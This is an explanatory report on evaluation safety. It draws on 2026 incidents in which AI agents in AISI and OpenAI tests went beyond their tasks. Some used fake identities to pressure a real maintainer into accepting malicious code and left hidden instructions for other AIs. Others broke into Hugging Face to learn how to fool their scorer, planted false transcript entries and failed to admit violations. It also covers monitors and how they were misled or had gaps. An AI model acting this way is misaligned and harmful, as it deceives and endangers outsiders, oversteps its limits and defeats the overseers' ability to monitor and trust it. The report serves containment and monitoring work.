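Whoever checks the runs should also be wary of the agents' explanations. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the record of Mythos 5's run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A staff member or a model judge could make the same mistake, so they should check what each candidate contacted before reading its reasons for thinking this was allowed.

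## Tests with live internet access or a breached boundary

Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake. In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and some of them used it against strangers. In the same month, OpenAI's agents reached outsiders by getting through a boundary OpenAI had set.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking skill. AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model tries to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the models' full abilities.

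In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This comes to 21% of Mythos 5's runs and 3% of Sol's. The two rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5, and later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left. The two models did rank in the same order in AISI's later simulations.

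In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to pressure a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

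Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had misconfigured the task in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. Some agents did the same when they had everything they needed, so the misconfiguration does not fully explain the behaviour. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. AISI still cannot say when the agents understood that their targets were real.

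These agents used an open internet connection that AISI had allowed, and did not breach any boundary. AISI had judged such a connection acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Operators should therefore approve live access for a particular model and task, and decide again when either changes.

### What live access would require

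Evaluators want live internet access because real attackers have it. A model that cannot look up documentation or download a tool may seem less dangerous than it is. Some ordinary tasks also need live access, such as comparing current air fares.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and revised its test designs, and it could resume most of the paused tests. AISI now requires its teams to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Often they can use a local server stocked with approved tools instead.

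Consent is harder to arrange. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed had never agreed to take part in a test. Companies do agree to let human testers attack their systems. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the contracts usually define the targets and the excluded systems, set conditions for stopping, and require the tester to report any contact with real customer data.

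An evaluator could make the same kind of agreement with a website owner who volunteers, but the owner can't consent on behalf of the site's users. If GitHub agreed to host a test project, the people an agent might write to would still have to agree themselves. It is safer to use test accounts on the real service and have the evaluator's own staff play the other people.

In a comparison run, the agreement also has to cover the number of candidates. A hotel that allows one trial booking has not agreed to let three candidates each reserve a room.

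### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a flag, as in Irregular's exercises. OpenAI intended the agents to work without open internet access or contact with one another.

The isolation failed in both respects. Between 10 and 13 July, agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

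OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

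The main board began on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task but a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to that agent.

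Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that paused because it did not want to harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack.

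### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' main goal was to understand the scorer, the software that would grade their work. Many had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how this check worked and how to fool it.

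OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Some probably were, especially early on. But OpenAI acknowledges that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and Wijk and colleagues' explanation better accounts for why they continued.

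That explanation has limits too. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the reading, and warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI also set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details, although they report that it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions.

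The evidence about difficult tasks is stronger. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have removed part of the motive by telling the agents how it would score them. But they would then also have known that a flag was enough, however they got it.

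### When candidates communicate

Some agents on the board looked for others with exactly the same task and teamed up with them. A comparison run gives every candidate the same task, so each one has potential teammates.

Suppose the shop's three models can all write to one shared folder. Model A spends 20 minutes finding out that the customer's order appears under an old email address, and saves a note about it. Model B reads the note and finishes in two minutes. The staff member sees that Model B was faster but can't tell that Model A did the difficult part.

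Copying also reduces the benefit of making several attempts. Suppose each model would succeed with probability p if it worked alone, and that B and C each have a probability c of copying A's answer instead. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)[c + (1 − c)(1 − p)]²

| How often B and C copy A | Chance of at least one success (p = 50%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 87.5% |
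| Half the time | 72% |
| Always | 50% |

If B and C always copy, the shop pays for three attempts and gets the benefit of one. The copies can also mislead the person choosing. Three models that independently propose a $40 refund give some reason to believe $40 is right, but two copies of A's answer add no further evidence.

Communication between agents can make their scores too high or too low. Sol agents and agents running on the research model used the same board, and some Sol agents repeated attacks that other agents had worked out. A test of Sol alone should not credit it with another model's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues also describe "recruiters" that persuaded agents with little budget left to help the group by trying experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. A reviewer who compared only the final results would have rated those agents as weak.

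Candidates can affect one another even if they run at different times. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and reused them. The agents ran on separate virtual machines but were connected through the public internet. Running candidates one after another would prevent this only if the operator also removed everything each one left behind.

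Agents may sometimes produce better work together. On OpenAI's board, they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues doubt even a long-running agent could have reached alone. A shop that only wants a good refund could reasonably let several models cooperate. But it would then have one joint candidate to approve or reject, and would learn little about which model did better.

OpenAI trains some models to work in teams through an official tool, and believes this training led them to improvise other ways to communicate when the tool was absent. Separate sandboxes are therefore not enough to keep candidates from communicating if the sandboxes share a supporting service, such as a store of software packages. Each candidate needs its own copy of any service it can write to.

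The operator can test for leaks before the run by writing a harmless marker from inside one candidate's sandbox and searching for it from the others. The search should include shared caches, logs and online accounts. If the marker turns up, a candidate could leave a message the same way.

### Monitoring and stopping

The boundary may fail despite such tests, so the operator also needs to detect failures. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July and had gone unnoticed because AISI had no monitor built to watch the test itself.

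OpenAI had several warnings but did not stop in time. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an internal service to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

A week later, the agents' activity crashed the same service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, one day before the main board appeared. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

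OpenAI has since changed how it handles uncertainty, which allowed the test to continue in June. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and they are supposed to notify staff of worrying activity within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

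Thirty minutes is still a long time for software that can send a payment in a second. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds. The shop can stop immediately, because a false alarm would only mean running the three models again. Its software should block the suspicious action, halt all three candidates and discard their staged effects. Halting only the candidate that raised the alarm would let the other two use the same gap.

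OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident. The agents had also described their plans openly in their reasoning. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as Mythos 5's did, so a good monitor should judge the actions separately too.

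Monitors can also have gaps. In October, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI has told the reviewers that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they have not checked the fixes. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that only an estimated 75 to 94% of the company's internal traffic from its stronger agents was eligible for monitoring.

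### Fewer runs at a time

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, many of them for days. With so many agents, only one has to discover a shared channel and tell the rest. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Limits on the number of agents, their running time and their spending therefore reduce the risk even when the boundary has an unknown fault.

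Running a large test in batches limits the damage further. If AISI had drawn 20 of its 122 runs at random and reviewed them before continuing, it would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one of the ten bad runs. The real chance might have been lower, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left. By the same reasoning, the shop should check its first 20 test refunds before it starts the next thousand.

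Reviewers should not rely on agents to report their own violations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cyber tests sometimes tried an out-of-scope or prohibited action. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit it.

The agents at OpenAI also ran without the instructions and safeguards that customers' agents have. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its ordinary product setup made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and only on ExploitGym, but they suggest that a shop using a released product to handle refunds faces a much smaller risk than a laboratory that has switched off its safeguards.

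### Contacts for affected parties

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved and reported them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced after the attack, and had also found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own records. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

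A named contact on each side might have shortened this. Before a test, the operator can list whom to call at every outside service an agent might reach if the boundary failed, and publish an address where outsiders can report suspicious traffic from the operator's machines. This would not help if an agent hid where its traffic came from, as one did in AISI's test.

AISI told GitHub what had happened before publishing its report. They then worked together to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had contacted. The shop's contact list would include its payment provider, its email host and the person responsible for telling customers. If a losing candidate has emailed a customer about a refund, that customer needs a correction even if the email did no other harm.

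### Reviewing logs

A log is useful only if the agents cannot change it. The agents on OpenAI's board looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These entries were small tests, meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding, unless OpenAI means a different set of records. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by recording network traffic and tool calls outside the sandbox, on a machine the agents can't reach.

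The record should also include the setup of each run. SC Media's commentary argues that customers who buy a test should be able to ask, months later, whether the test used a configuration that turned out to be faulty. The shop could save the sandbox version, the network settings and a list of shared services with each candidate. If it later discovered that candidates could read one another's files, it would know which comparisons to throw out.

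Old records are worth reviewing even without a known incident. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, and METR has made a first scan of its own.

### What OpenAI changed, and the September training run

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the attack and locked away its weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. It is narrowing outbound network access and moving high-risk work to more isolated machines with two independent layers of network controls. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools, and it is building software to shut down a whole category of tests at once. Its planned escalation rules will cover unauthorised coordination between runs, among other behaviours.

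OpenAI is also changing its training to teach models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. In its own investigation, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training that succeeded by probing systems outside the task, and that this behavior became more common.

Another incident followed on 20 September, during a training run rather than an evaluation. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a network filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in other work that let its most capable models use tools. A breach during training carries an extra danger because the developer may unknowingly reward the model for it and teach it to try again.

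On 16 October, three US government agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* defines these as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits of their task or of human oversight without instruction from an operator or attacker. The article argues that organisations should also report near misses in a common form, stating the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how staff contained it and the effects. For a comparison run, the report should also name the other candidates and any service they shared with the agent, because they may have read or reused what it left behind.
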